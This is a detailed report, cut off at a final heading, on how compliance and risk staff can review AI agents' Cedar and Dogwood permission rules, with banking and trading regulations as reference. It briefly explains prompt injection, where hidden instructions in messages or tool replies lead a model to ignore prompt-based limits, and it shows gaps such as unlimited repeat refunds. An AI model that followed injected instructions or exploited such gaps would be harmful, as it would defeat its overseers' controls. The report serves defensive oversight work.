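# Making an AI agent's permission rules legible to non-technical risk and compliance staff

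## What an agent's permission rules are and who approves them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling software tools. An agent in a retailer's customer-service department might use one tool to look up an order and another to issue a refund. The agent chooses its own steps, so the retailer cannot know in advance which refunds it will try to make. Permission rules limit what the agent may do, and software checks each action against them before it goes ahead. Engineers usually write these rules in a formal language. The people who must approve them often work in compliance, risk management or the business itself, and many cannot read code.

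Companies have used permission rules for decades to decide which employees may open which files, a practice security engineers call access control. With AI agents, the rules govern a requester whose behavior nobody can fully predict. In both cases, the approver needs to know what the rules will allow, what they will refuse, and what they leave uncovered, and the rules are legible if a reviewer can work this out.

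### How a tool call gets its answer

The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. Ordinary software reads that text and, when the text specifies a tool to use, makes a tool call, which is a single request to use that tool with particular arguments. *Policy Overview*, in Amazon Web Services' documentation for its agent platform, shows a sample call to a refund tool with two arguments, an order number (12345) and an amount (450).

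On that platform, the call first reaches a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. The gateway also receives a login token, which records who is calling. It builds a request from the call and the token and sends it to the policy engine, the program that checks each tool call against the rules and allows or refuses it. The tool runs only if the engine allows the call; otherwise, the agent gets an error message.

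AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that a language model does not reliably tell commands from data, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a customer's message or a tool's reply, and the model may follow it. Because an attacker can steer the model this way, it can't be relied on to enforce its own limits, and the permission check should sit outside the agent. AWS also considers asking a person to approve every action, but objects that people tire of approving.

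An approver should know that the checkpoint covers only the traffic that passes through the gateway. Within that traffic, it checks only tool calls and always lets through the ready-made prompts and documents that a connected server may offer, according to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*. A tool appears in the list that an agent can see if the rules would permit some call to it. The engine may still refuse the particular call that the agent makes, so the list doesn't show exactly what the agent is permitted to do.

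### The written policy, the prompt and the enforceable rule

Suppose the retailer's policy manual contains this sentence: "Service staff may refund up to $500 for faulty goods, once per order; a manager approves anything larger." That is the written policy, the organisation's rules that compliance staff keep in ordinary language. NIST, the US standards institute, calls such statements *natural language policy* in its glossary and describes them as human expressions that people can translate into rules a machine enforces.

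A developer may also paste the sentence into the agent's prompt, the text that tells the model its role and how to behave. This doesn't enforce the rule, though a compliance officer who sees the familiar wording there may well take it for a control. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* calls authorisation by prompt alone insufficient, because clever phrasing can get a model to disregard its instructions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), likewise recommends blocking a tool over telling the agent not to use it. It still allows safeguards that rely on a model's judgement where no fixed rule will capture the risk, as with harmful content.

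The enforceable rule is a statement in a formal language that the policy engine applies to every tool call. Most organisations that use such rules keep them in text files that they can version, test and review, a practice called policy as code. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (2025) lists several languages for this, including Rego and XACML. The examples here are in Cedar, which AWS developed. In one AWS walkthrough, an engineer saves a refund rule in a file named `refund_policy.cedar`, adds the file to the project and deploys it. AWS's product can also draft a rule from an English sentence, which has its own risks.

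*Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) proposes a format for generative AI policies and requires that non-programmers be able to read it, since engineers, lawyers and compliance officers have to work on it together. It also rejects free-form English as too ambiguous to enforce or test reliably. These two requirements conflict, and trying to meet both causes most of the difficulty in approving an agent's rules.

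### The $500 refund rule

AWS uses the following rule as its running example. The gateway's identifier is shortened here, and the notes after the double slashes, which the engine ignores, were added for this report.

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,                          // the caller
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",  // the tool
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"...refund-gateway"         // the checkpoint
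)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&                    // the token names someone
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&  // and the name is right
  context.input.amount < 500                         // and the sum is small enough
};
```

In AWS's English, the user "refund-agent" may process refunds only when the amount is less than $500.

The first word, `permit`, is the rule's effect; the only other possible effect is `forbid`. The lines in round brackets specify who is asking, for what, and where. `principal` is the caller, and the first line requires a caller who has logged in through OAuth, a common login standard. `action` is the tool, identified by its exact name; the double equals sign means "is exactly". `resource` is the gateway that the call passes through, though a newcomer might take it for the refund or the customer's account.

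The conditions follow `when`, and all of them must hold because `&&` means "and". `hasTag` checks that the login token contains a username, and `getTag` reads the username and compares it with "refund-agent". The last condition requires the amount in the tool call to be below 500.

The rule doesn't specify a currency. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that the platform takes a rule's vocabulary from the tool's description, which gives each argument a type, such as whole number or decimal. Whether 500 means dollars or cents depends on how the refund tool treats the number, so an approver has to ask the engineer. Much of what the engine receives also has no effect on the rule's result. In AWS's sample, this includes the order number and the "admin" role in the caller's token.

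Some of the facts a rule can test are more reliable than others. AWS points out that the model cannot alter what is in the login token, whereas the arguments of a tool call come from the model. This hardly matters for the refund amount, because the tool pays out the same figure that the engine checked. It matters a good deal for a claim about the world, such as the reason for the refund, which one of AWS's sample calls gives as "Defective product" in a third argument. A rule that required this reason would establish only that the agent had entered those words, not that the product was defective.

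### How the engine combines many rules

One engine can hold up to 1,000 rules, according to AWS's *Limitations*. Cedar's documentation sets out how it reaches a single decision:

1. If any forbid rule matches the call, the engine refuses it.
2. If no forbid matches and at least one permit does, the engine allows it.
3. If nothing matches, the engine refuses.

The third step is default deny, which means a call is refused if no rule permits it. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, explains that the order of the rules in the file has no effect, and that the same call with the same rules and data always gets the same answer. AWS reports a proof by automated reasoning that Cedar's decision procedure denies by default, lets forbid rules override permit rules, and gives the same result whatever the order of the rules.

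With the refund rule as the only rule in the engine, three calls come out like this:

| Caller | Amount | Does the permit match? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund-agent | $499 | Yes | Allow |
| refund-agent | $500 | No, 500 is not less than 500 | Refuse |
| returns-clerk | $100 | No, the username is different | Refuse |

A reviewer is most likely to make a mistake in the middle row, and AWS's own documentation contains one there. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement as "$500 or less" but enforces it with a rule that uses `< 500`. An amount of exactly $500 meets the requirement but not the rule's condition. The retailer's imagined policy, which says "up to $500", would have the same problem.

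Both refusals happen by default, so no rule is recorded as the cause. In AWS's example, the error message is only that no policy applies to the request. Someone reading the log would have to work out whether the amount or the caller caused the refusal.

A second rule, from AWS's walkthrough, permits any caller to make refunds under $1,000. If both rules covered the same tool, the engine would allow all three calls, because one matching permit is enough. The "only" in AWS's English version of the $500 rule is therefore true only until someone adds a broader permit. Cedar's documentation says default deny makes rules easier to understand, because a reader only has to consider what each rule contains. A reader can tell from a single permit what it grants, but has to check all the other permits to know whether its limit holds.

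AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends a forbid rule when a restriction must still apply after other rules are added. Its example pairs a permit that lets all users view a model's results with a forbid that blocks the highly sensitive ones. A forbid on refunds of $500 or more would keep the retailer's limit in place whatever permits were added later. A forbid can have an exception, which starts with `unless`. When the exception applies, the forbid doesn't block the call, but the call still needs a permit.

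Less intuitively, the engine skips any rule that causes an error during evaluation. Cedar's designers chose this so that a mistake in the 101st rule would not suddenly stop an application that had worked well with 100. Skipping a permit rule has mild consequences because it can only reduce approvals, but a skipped forbid rule no longer blocks anything. AWS prevents many such errors by checking new rules against the tools' descriptions.

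An approver also needs to know whether the engine is enforcing its decisions. In log-only mode, it records what it would have decided but lets every call through, including the $500 refund. AWS advises trying this mode on live traffic before switching to enforcement.

### Who takes part in a sign-off

A sign-off is a named person's recorded approval of a set of rules before it takes effect. Several people usually contribute, and the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) is a common way to describe their roles. The IIA's *Statements of Position* presents a version of the model updated in July 2026. The first line runs the business and owns its risks, the second provides expertise and challenge, and the third is internal audit.

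The business owner, in the first line, runs the refund operation, knows why the limit is $500 and answers for the results. The engineer turns the written policy into rules, tests them, and knows what the refund tool does with the number it receives. In the second line, the compliance officer checks the rules against the written policy and the law behind it. The risk officer asks how much the agent could still lose or damage while obeying every rule, and whether the organisation can accept that. Law and supervisory guidance add duties to some of these roles.

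The internal auditor should not approve the rules. In the Three Lines Model, as summarised by Mims (2026) in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, internal audit gives independent assurance without taking on management's responsibility or decision-making power. The auditor later checks that the approval happened, that the approved rules are the ones in force and that the engine's decisions match them. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a log of every decision that could support this check.

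Some organisations divide the work differently. IMDA's illustration divides responsibilities among four groups: senior decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. The decision makers set limits and the product teams build the agent, but no group is assigned to compare the finished rules with the written policy. A case from PwC Singapore in the same framework comes closer. The owner of a report-drafting agent is accountable for its use, a technology risk team advises on controls and access rights, and a separate team builds the system.

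Any such division of work also divides the knowledge needed to check the rules. The engineer may never have read the clause that limits refunds to one per order, while the compliance officer knows the clause well but can't see that the file has no corresponding rule.

### Four abilities that make up legibility

AWS claims on its security blog that auditors without a technical background can understand an example rule written in Cedar. The rule gives a bulk discount to platinum customers who order at least 50 items, except on limited-edition and seasonal products. The post reports no test with auditors, and it prints the rule's meaning in English directly below the rule. AWS's *Policy Overview* makes the more modest claim that Cedar's syntax is clear to developers.

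Even if the claim is right, approval takes more than understanding one rule. A reviewer needs four abilities:

1. To understand a rule's words: that `<` leaves out 500 itself, for example, or that `resource` means the gateway.
2. To predict the rules' decisions on a particular call, with every permit and forbid taken together.
3. To notice a missing rule. The retailer allows one refund per order, but under the $500 rule the agent could refund the same order ten times at $499, and the engine would allow each call.
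4. To know which parts of the written policy are not enforced. The engine cannot tell whether goods are faulty. It can refuse a refund of $800, but somebody has to build the route by which a manager approves it.

The third and fourth abilities overlap, but they lead to different action. Somebody could write a missing rule. For example, AWS's platform also supports Dogwood, a language whose rules can take account of earlier calls in the same session, so an engineer could at least block repeat refunds within a session. But there may be no rule that can enforce an unenforced part of the policy. The organisation then has to rely on the prompt, a person or luck, and the approver should know which. Even experts can find it hard to tell what a rule can enforce. AWS's schema page lists the tool's inputs as the only context that an ordinary rule can use, while its security blog shows a rule that compares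 an order's date with the current time.

Someone who has one of these four abilities may lack another. For example, a person who can paraphrase the refund rule perfectly may still miss the repeat refunds, because no line in the file mentions them. We therefore judge the evidence by these four abilities and don't treat a finding about one as a finding about the others.

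## What law and supervisory guidance ask of the people who sign off

For fifteen years, US bank supervisors have issued guidance on how a bank should review its quantitative software and who is fit to do it. They wrote it for statistical models, such as the formula that scores a loan applicant, and the current version covers neither AI agents nor the rules that limit them. Market regulators have taken a different approach with trading firms, which have long let software act within preset limits. EU and US law covers what the people overseeing that software must know or sign.

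The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its *Statement Clarifying the Role of Supervisory Guidance* says that guidance does not have the force of law and that the agency does not take enforcement action based on it.

Bank supervisors do not oversee the retailer in the refund example, so suppose instead that a large bank uses the same $500 rule to limit an agent that refunds card fees.

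### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. A model here is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, a usage that predates today's language models.

A permission rule was probably not a model even under the banking agencies' broad 2011 definition, because they required a model's output to be quantitative and a policy engine returns only "allow" or "refuse". A cautious bank might still have treated it as one. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, notes that the agencies' examples of what a model might do included "measuring compliance with internal limits", and checking refunds against a $500 limit sounds like an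 example of that.

On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 text. The new guidance is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The main changes for a reviewer, drawn from Sullivan & Cromwell's comparison, are these:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
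|---|---|---|
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| The board | The board or its delegates approve model policies and review them yearly | Clear roles and accountability, with no specific duties for the board |
| Independence of reviewers | Detailed advice, including pay tied to the quality of their reviews | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Departing from the guidance | Formally non-binding, but tied to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

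Most of these changes leave more decisions to the bank. Someone who approved a model under SR 11-7 knew that it would be reviewed again within a year. Under SR 26-2, the bank has to decide what should trigger another review.

### Effective challenge and the work around it

Both versions rely on effective challenge. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines this as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and get appropriate changes made, from development to monitoring. These experts need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change.

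For the bank's refund rule, effective challenge might mean that a reviewer asks why the rule has `< 500` when the policy allows refunds "up to $500", and the engineer corrects it before launch. This fails if the reviewer lacks the expertise to think of the question, or lacks the standing to keep the engineer from dismissing it because the project is late.

Validation is the formal check of whether a model performs as expected and what its limitations are. It generally happens before first use. If a bank needs to use the model sooner, the agencies suggest that it tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider controls such as capping its use or monitoring it more closely.

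Conceptual soundness is the part of validation that covers the design's assumptions, its choice of data and the judgements behind them. A reviewer of the refund rule would ask whether a username and an amount are the right facts to test, and whether the bank can trust where they come from.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. For example, a bank can compare a credit model's forecasts with which borrowers defaulted over the next few years. A refund rule makes no forecast, so its reviewer has to compare its decisions with something else, most naturally the decision that follows from the written policy for the same request. Trial runs, including log-only mode, are one way to collect cases for that comparison.

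The agencies expect monitoring after approval to pick up changes in products, clients or markets. If the bank introduced a card with a $600 annual fee, for example, the refund rule would refuse every full refund of that fee. The rule would be working as written, with no coding mistake, but it would no longer suit the business.

A bank's model inventory should hold enough information for the bank to understand its risks one model at a time and in aggregate. The aggregate view is especially useful for permission rules, because a broad permit in one file can undo a careful limit in another. Documentation helps the bank keep track of recommendations, responses and exceptions. If the compliance officer accepts that the engine cannot check the stated reason for a refund, that exception is worth recording, because a successor may otherwise assume that the engine checks it.

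Under SR 26-2, internal auditors generally evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them, but don't repeat the validation. This matches their role in the Three Lines Model.

### Why permission rules fall outside SR 26-2

None of this applies directly to the refund rule. The agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. They exclude "deterministic rule-based processes and software" with no such theories behind their design or use. A policy engine that compares a number with 500, and always returns the same result for the same call, closely fits this exclusion.

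A footnote contains the other exclusion, which covers generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." The OCC repeats both exclusions in the body of its bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). A bank can therefore leave out the permission rules either as deterministic software separate from the agent or as part of an agentic AI model.

The scope is less clear if the bank's analysts chose the $500 figure with a statistical model of fraud losses. Their model would be in scope, and the rule arguably also has a statistical theory underpinning its design. The agencies don't address this case. A sensible bank would probably validate the analysis that produced the number and review the rule separately.

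In the footnote, the agencies write that a bank should rely on its own practices for managing risk when it decides what oversight and controls to apply to anything outside the guidance. Sullivan & Cromwell read this to mean that excluded tools are still subject to the general expectations for bank risk management. That seems right, but it gives a compliance officer no procedure to follow, so the bank has to decide who reviews the permission rules, what they look at and when they repeat the review.

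Other obligations may still apply because of what the agent does. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, a post on a trade blog for internal auditors, gives several examples. An assistant that summarises customers' private data comes under information security standards, and one from a vendor comes under guidance on third parties. A bank that denies credit must give specific reasons, whatever software contributed to the denial. The post also warns about the "orphan", an AI use that the bank has excluded from model risk management and no other department has taken on, so it has no named owner or approval record. An agent's permission rules could easily become an orphan, since the model risk team can correctly say they are not its responsibility.

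Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies write that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. They add that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank whose agent paid out millions in improper refunds could not defend itself against a charge of unsafe practice by citing SR 26-2's exclusions.

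In April the OCC also announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agentic AI. Such a request collects comments and often comes before new guidance. It does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) still described it as a plan in May, and the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) lists no such request between late April and June 11. Regulatory Council's post of December 3 still treats the April exclusion as current. This evidence is limited, so a bank that depends on the answer should check the Federal Register, where US agencies publish such requests.

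### The OCC's framework for examiners

In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, introduced a framework to help the agency's examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence". The OCC took the term from an executive order and uses it for the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, including their potential, not just for machines that surpass people. The framework would therefore cover AI agents such as a bank's refund agent.

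The OCC's framework for bank examiners shows banks the questions an examiner may ask. It sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves.

*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for state examiners. So a compliance officer may well have to explain an agent's permission rules to an examiner, even though no guidance prescribes how to approve them.

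The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow, and that technical sophistication matters less. For example, "a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions" could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. A permission rule can control a great deal of money even if it is too simple to count as a model, which SR 26-2 might lead readers to overlook.

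Permitted use is the part of the framework closest to permission rules. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank may document before deployment and again after a material change. The right-hand column below shows how much of that list a reader could find in the $500 rule.

| What a bank may document | What the $500 rule contains |
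|---|---|
| What the agent is designed to do | Refunds, but not what they are for |
| What it is not designed to do | Nothing; default deny refuses other calls without listing them |
| Who or what may invoke it | The caller of the refund tool, but not which staff or customers may start the agent |
| The data and systems it may access | One tool, through one gateway |
| The actions it could take | Refunds below 500, with no limit on how many |
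| When a person must review its work or suspend it | Nothing |

The table shows why a bank shouldn't treat the file of rules as its record of permitted use. It also suggests having the compliance officer write the six entries in ordinary language before seeing any code. The officer can then compare the rules with those entries and easily spot a missing rule from an empty cell on the right. Reading the file is least helpful for noticing missing rules. Somebody still has to make the comparison, and repeat it whenever either document changes.

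According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may also consider how reversible a decision is and how broad the agent's permissions are when it classifies risk. It may treat broad permissions and tool access as part of the attack surface, the places where an intruder could get in, and it may give someone authority to approve the agent at meaningful points in its lifecycle. Raising the refund limit from $500 to $5,000 adds one character to the file, so a bank that defined a material change by the amount of code altered would miss it.

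The framework also distinguishes a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. A person who signs off on permission rules approves a whole class of future actions and may never see any of them, so the sign-off is neither kind of human control.

Approval in advance may be becoming more important. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026, executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. Singapore's IMDA, in its framework for agents, recommends checkpoints at which a person must approve single actions, particularly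 high-stakes or irreversible ones. The two views are compatible if the permission rules settle routine calls and send the rest to a person. But then a mistake in the rules can also keep a case that needs review from reaching anyone.

### Two rules for automated trading

Trading algorithms pose a similar problem. A firm writes software that sends orders by itself, faster than anyone could approve them, and controls in the software keep the orders within limits. The people responsible for compliance often wrote none of the software. Two legal texts address this problem, and both are binding, unlike SR 26-2.

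Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 2 requires a firm to ensure that its compliance staff have "at least a general understanding" of how its trading systems and algorithms operate. Those staff must be in continuous contact with people in the firm who have detailed technical knowledge. They must also have access to the kill function, which cancels the firm's unexecuted orders in an emergency, or be able at any time to reach someone who does. A firm that outsources compliance must give the outside reviewers the same access to information as its own staff would have.

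Under Article 2, compliance staff don't have to read code, and they aren't the approvers. Under Article 5, a person designated by senior management authorises each new algorithm and each substantial update. Under Article 9, the firm validates its systems every year. The risk management function writes the validation report and must involve staff with the necessary technical knowledge. Internal audit, if the firm has that function, audits the report, and senior management approves it. The regulation is written on the assumption that no one in this chain will know everything, and it legally requires contact between them.

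In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to a trading venue. It gives more detail about the controls and much less about what anyone has to understand. A firm must document and maintain risk controls reasonably designed to prevent orders above preset credit or capital thresholds. The controls must also reject orders of excessive price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

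Those requirements are a good test of the refund rule. The $500 limit controls the size of a single transaction, but the rule has no equivalent of the SEC's controls on accumulated exposure, on size over a short period, or on duplicates. A compliance officer with the SEC's list could find the missing limit on repeat refunds without reading any Cedar, by asking the engineer to point to the rule for each item.

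The firm must review its controls regularly, and at least once a year it must review its market access business to make sure the controls are effective. The chief executive then certifies each year that the controls and procedures comply with the rule and that the firm carried out the review. The rule does not require the chief executive to understand the software, but certifying makes them answerable, which gives them a reason to find out whether the people below them have done their work. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, which is covered in the case reports later on.

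Each approach has a weakness that the other partly covers. Under the EU regulation, a firm could have well-informed compliance staff whose doubts never reach the person who authorises the algorithm. Under the SEC rule, a chief executive could sign after a chain of assurances in which each person relied on the one below. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could name the individual accountable for each agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call. For permission rules, the bank would also need to know whether that individual could say what the agent may do.

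Neither law was written for refund agents, and each covers an AI agent only if the agent does the kind of trading the law regulates. Both are useful as worked examples of how to divide responsibility, but they aren't evidence that the division catches errors, because people who are required to have a general understanding may not have it.

### When the approver cannot read the rules

Effective challenge requires expertise. In SR 26-2 the agencies write that technical knowledge and modelling expertise make possible "meaningful critique, and sound judgment about model performance and risk". A compliance officer who cannot read Cedar has the independence to object to a rule, and often the standing to block it, but may be unable to see what is wrong with it. The engineer who wrote the rule has the expertise but lacks the independence and often the standing. If the officer signs anyway, the bank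 has recorded an approval without effective challenge.

The agencies ask for "appropriate" expertise, which for a permission rule surely includes knowing the refund policy, the law behind it and how customers and staff get round it. The officer has this expertise, and it helps a reviewer notice what is missing, but it doesn't help them predict what several interacting permit and forbid rules will do.

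In SR 26-2, the agencies encourage the people who use a model, and business managers affected by it, to question its methods and assumptions, particularly when results are unexpected. They place this under development and use, and keep validation for people with technical knowledge. But they also describe effective challenge as the work of "individuals", in the plural, and do not require one person to supply the expertise, independence and standing all at once.

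A bank can respond by training its reviewers, by pairing them with engineers, or by making the rules easier to read.

Training has the clearest legal precedent, in Article 2's standard of general understanding. If the language is small, a compliance officer can realistically learn what `permit`, `principal` and `<` mean, and that a forbid always overrides a permit, without becoming a programmer. The officer then doesn't have to depend entirely on someone else's account of the rules. But a writer who presumably knew the language well missed the mismatch over exactly $500 in AWS's own documentation. A reviewer with a general understanding who looks at a rule file twice a year is unlikely to do better by reading alone.

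Pairing the officer with an engineer supplies the technical knowledge the officer lacks. The EU regulation requires something close to this through the continuous contact under Article 2 and the technical staff who must help with the yearly validation. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion article, calls for a "multidisciplinary bench of experts" for similar reasons. However, the officer may end up approving the engineer's explanation rather than the rules themselves. If the engineer also wrote the rules, a misunderstanding of the policy will appear in both the code and the explanation, so comparing the two won't reveal it. SR 26-2 warns about similar conflicts of interest between the groups that develop models and those that validate them. The officer therefore needs a second engineer who did not write the rules and whose manager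 isn't waiting for the launch. A small bank may not have such a person and may need to hire one from outside.

Making the rules easier to read would reduce the training and explanation everyone needs, including the auditor, the examiner and the officer's successor, who will not have been in the meeting. Regulators have said little about readability. The closest they come is in SR 26-2, where the agencies accept measures of interpretability as one way to assess some models, and in the OCC's framework, which by Morrison Foerster's account includes explainability among the factors in an agent's risk. Neither is a request for rules that a lay reader can follow. Poor attempts at readability also carry a risk. If the bank puts a plain English summary beside each rule, the officer will read the summary, but the engine will enforce only the code, and the two may differ.

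Of the three options, pairing the officer with an independent engineer has the best support in the regulatory texts, because only it can bring expertise, independence and standing to the same review. The officer still needs some training in the rules to know what to ask. More readable rules would make both the pairing and the training easier, but even perfectly readable rules wouldn't give anyone the authority to reject them.

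The sign-off record can follow the same division of labour. The compliance officer attests that every sentence of the written policy has either a matching rule or an acknowledged gap. The second engineer attests that the rules give the expected answer on a list of cases the officer chose, including one at exactly $500 and one with a repeat refund. Regulatory Council advises auditors to look for a record of who approved a use and on what basis. From a single signature on the whole file, auditors would learn who approved it, but not which parts that person could judge.

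## How meaning changes between an English sentence and an enforceable rule

A compliance officer who attests that every sentence of a written policy has a matching rule needs to know how a sentence and its rule can differ. The sentence may have two reasonable meanings, only one of which the rule enforces. The rule may leave out a condition, or it may match the sentence until someone adds another rule alongside it.

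A language model may also have written the first draft of a rule. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a new AWS service uses a model to draft rules from procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. A rule drafted from a log has no source sentence, so a reviewer can compare it only with what the agent did before. An earlier AWS tool is easier to study because the AWS post *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (August 2026) shows English sentences next to the rules the tool made from them.

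### Dogwood and the retail-bank agent

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes the policy language Cedar as "stateless by design", meaning that it evaluates each tool call without any record of what the agent did earlier. Many compliance rules, such as a daily limit on transfers or an identity check before a payment, need such a record.

Dogwood, which AWS released as open source in the summer of 2026, extends Cedar with rules that can depend on earlier events in the same session, a series of calls grouped under one identifier. A condition marked `temporal` searches or adds up those events. Every valid Cedar rule is also valid in Dogwood, and the engine combines rules in the same way. However, InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) points out that Cedar's tools for formal analysis don't work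 on temporal conditions.

AWS's example is an imaginary retail bank whose customer-service agent has five tools. They let it verify a caller's identity, move money between a customer's own accounts, refund disputed charges, open dispute cases and ask a supervisor to approve a charge. The compliance team gives the translation tool the same document it keeps for human staff.

Human staff resolve many of the gaps in an instruction themselves. A teller told to stop a customer's transfers at $50,000 would probably ask whether a failed transfer counts toward the total. The translation tool produces a rule that either counts failed transfers or excludes them, and the compliance team finds out which only by reading the rule or testing it.

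### Four steps from document to rules

The tool turns the bank's document into Dogwood in four steps:

1. It splits the document into single rules, each about a particular tool or set of tools, because one numbered clause often contains several duties.
2. It decides which of these rules Dogwood can express and sets the others aside.
3. It translates the remaining rules, using a schema that lists the agent's tools, the arguments they take and the results they return.
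4. It validates each draft with Dogwood's own software. If a draft fails, the tool translates the rule again with the error messages in view, for a limited number of rounds.

The bank gets back the validated rules, each with the English that produced it, and the English rules that the tool set aside. The tool sets these aside before translation because a sentence that Dogwood can't express might otherwise become a rule that passes validation but enforces something else.

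Some meaning can disappear before the first step. AWS recommends cutting a document down to its rules if it mixes them with background and commentary. Whoever does this could easily cut an exception buried in the commentary, such as more generous refunds for bereaved customers. The officer should therefore keep the original document and compare the rules with it.

Splitting a sentence into separate rules can also change its meaning. One of the bank's sentences allows refunds only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. UTC and only up to $2,500. The tool correctly produced a single permit with both conditions. If it had produced one permit for the hours and another for the amount, a refund would have had to meet only one of the conditions, since the engine needs only one matching permit. The engine would then have allowed a $10,000 refund at noon or a $2,000 refund at midnight.

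The English returned with each Dogwood rule is the single rule produced by the split. If the split lost a condition, the English and the Dogwood will match each other but not the bank's document, so an officer who reads only the pairs won't notice the error.

AWS also deletes unused drafts after seven days, according to its developer reference page *start-policy-generation*. A compliance team that takes two weeks to review a draft should save a copy, or it may approve a newly generated draft that differs from the one it read.

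### What validation leaves unchecked

A rule passes validation if the software can parse it and every name in it exists in the schema. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes the same kind of check for Cedar, whose validator compares each entity, attribute and action in a policy with the schema. AWS says validation doesn't confirm that a rule has the meaning its author intended, and leaves that judgement to "the person who owns the document".

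The bank's identity rule shows how much validation can miss. In English, the agent must not start a transfer unless the caller has passed an identity check for that same account in the previous 15 minutes. The tool produced this, to which explanatory notes are added:

```
permit ( principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"initiate_transfer", resource )
when temporal {
    formerly within 15m                              // in the last 15 minutes
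    AgentCore::Action::"verify_identity"::response{  // an identity check finished
        input.account: context.input.account,        // for the account in this transfer
        output.verified: true                        // and the caller passed it
    }
};
```

If the translation had left out the line with `verified: true`, a caller who failed the identity check could still make a transfer, because the rule would require the check to finish but not to pass. Without the line about the account, a caller who had passed the check for one account could move money out of another. Both shortened rules would be well formed, so validation would accept them.

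Another AWS post from the same month contains real mismatches of this kind. In AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), an imaginary private bank's compliance team sets seven requirements for an agent that trades on behalf of clients, and AWS gives code for each. At least five of the seven don't match:

| The compliance team's requirement | What the code does |
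|---|---|
| Fetch the client's profile, then the portfolio, before any trade | Imposes the sequence on rebalancing a portfolio, not on trades |
| The portfolio in a trade must be one listed in the client's profile | Compares profile numbers and never looks at the portfolio number |
| Prices must be at most 1 minute old | Requires prices at most 30 seconds old |
| No more than $60,000 of trades in a session | Adds up a cost figure from price lookups, not from trades |
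| No trades after 15 minutes without contact from the advisor | Permits trades only when there has been no contact for 15 minutes |

This code shows that specialists who know the language can publish such mismatches without noticing them. It isn't evidence of how often the translation tool makes mistakes, because AWS presents the code as worked examples and doesn't attribute it to the tool. Benchmark tests, covered later, measure error rates.

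A patient officer could find several of these errors without learning to program. They could see that `30s` is not one minute, and they should question a limit on trades that mentions only `get_market_price`. The reversed rule is harder to spot, because the reader has to work out that `permit ... unless` an advisor was recently in contact means the opposite of what the compliance team asked for.

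The 30-second error also shows why the English beside a rule can mislead. AWS restates each requirement just above its code, and its restatement of this one contains the same error. A reader can spot the mismatch only by going back to the compliance team's list at the top of the post.

### Attempted and completed transfers

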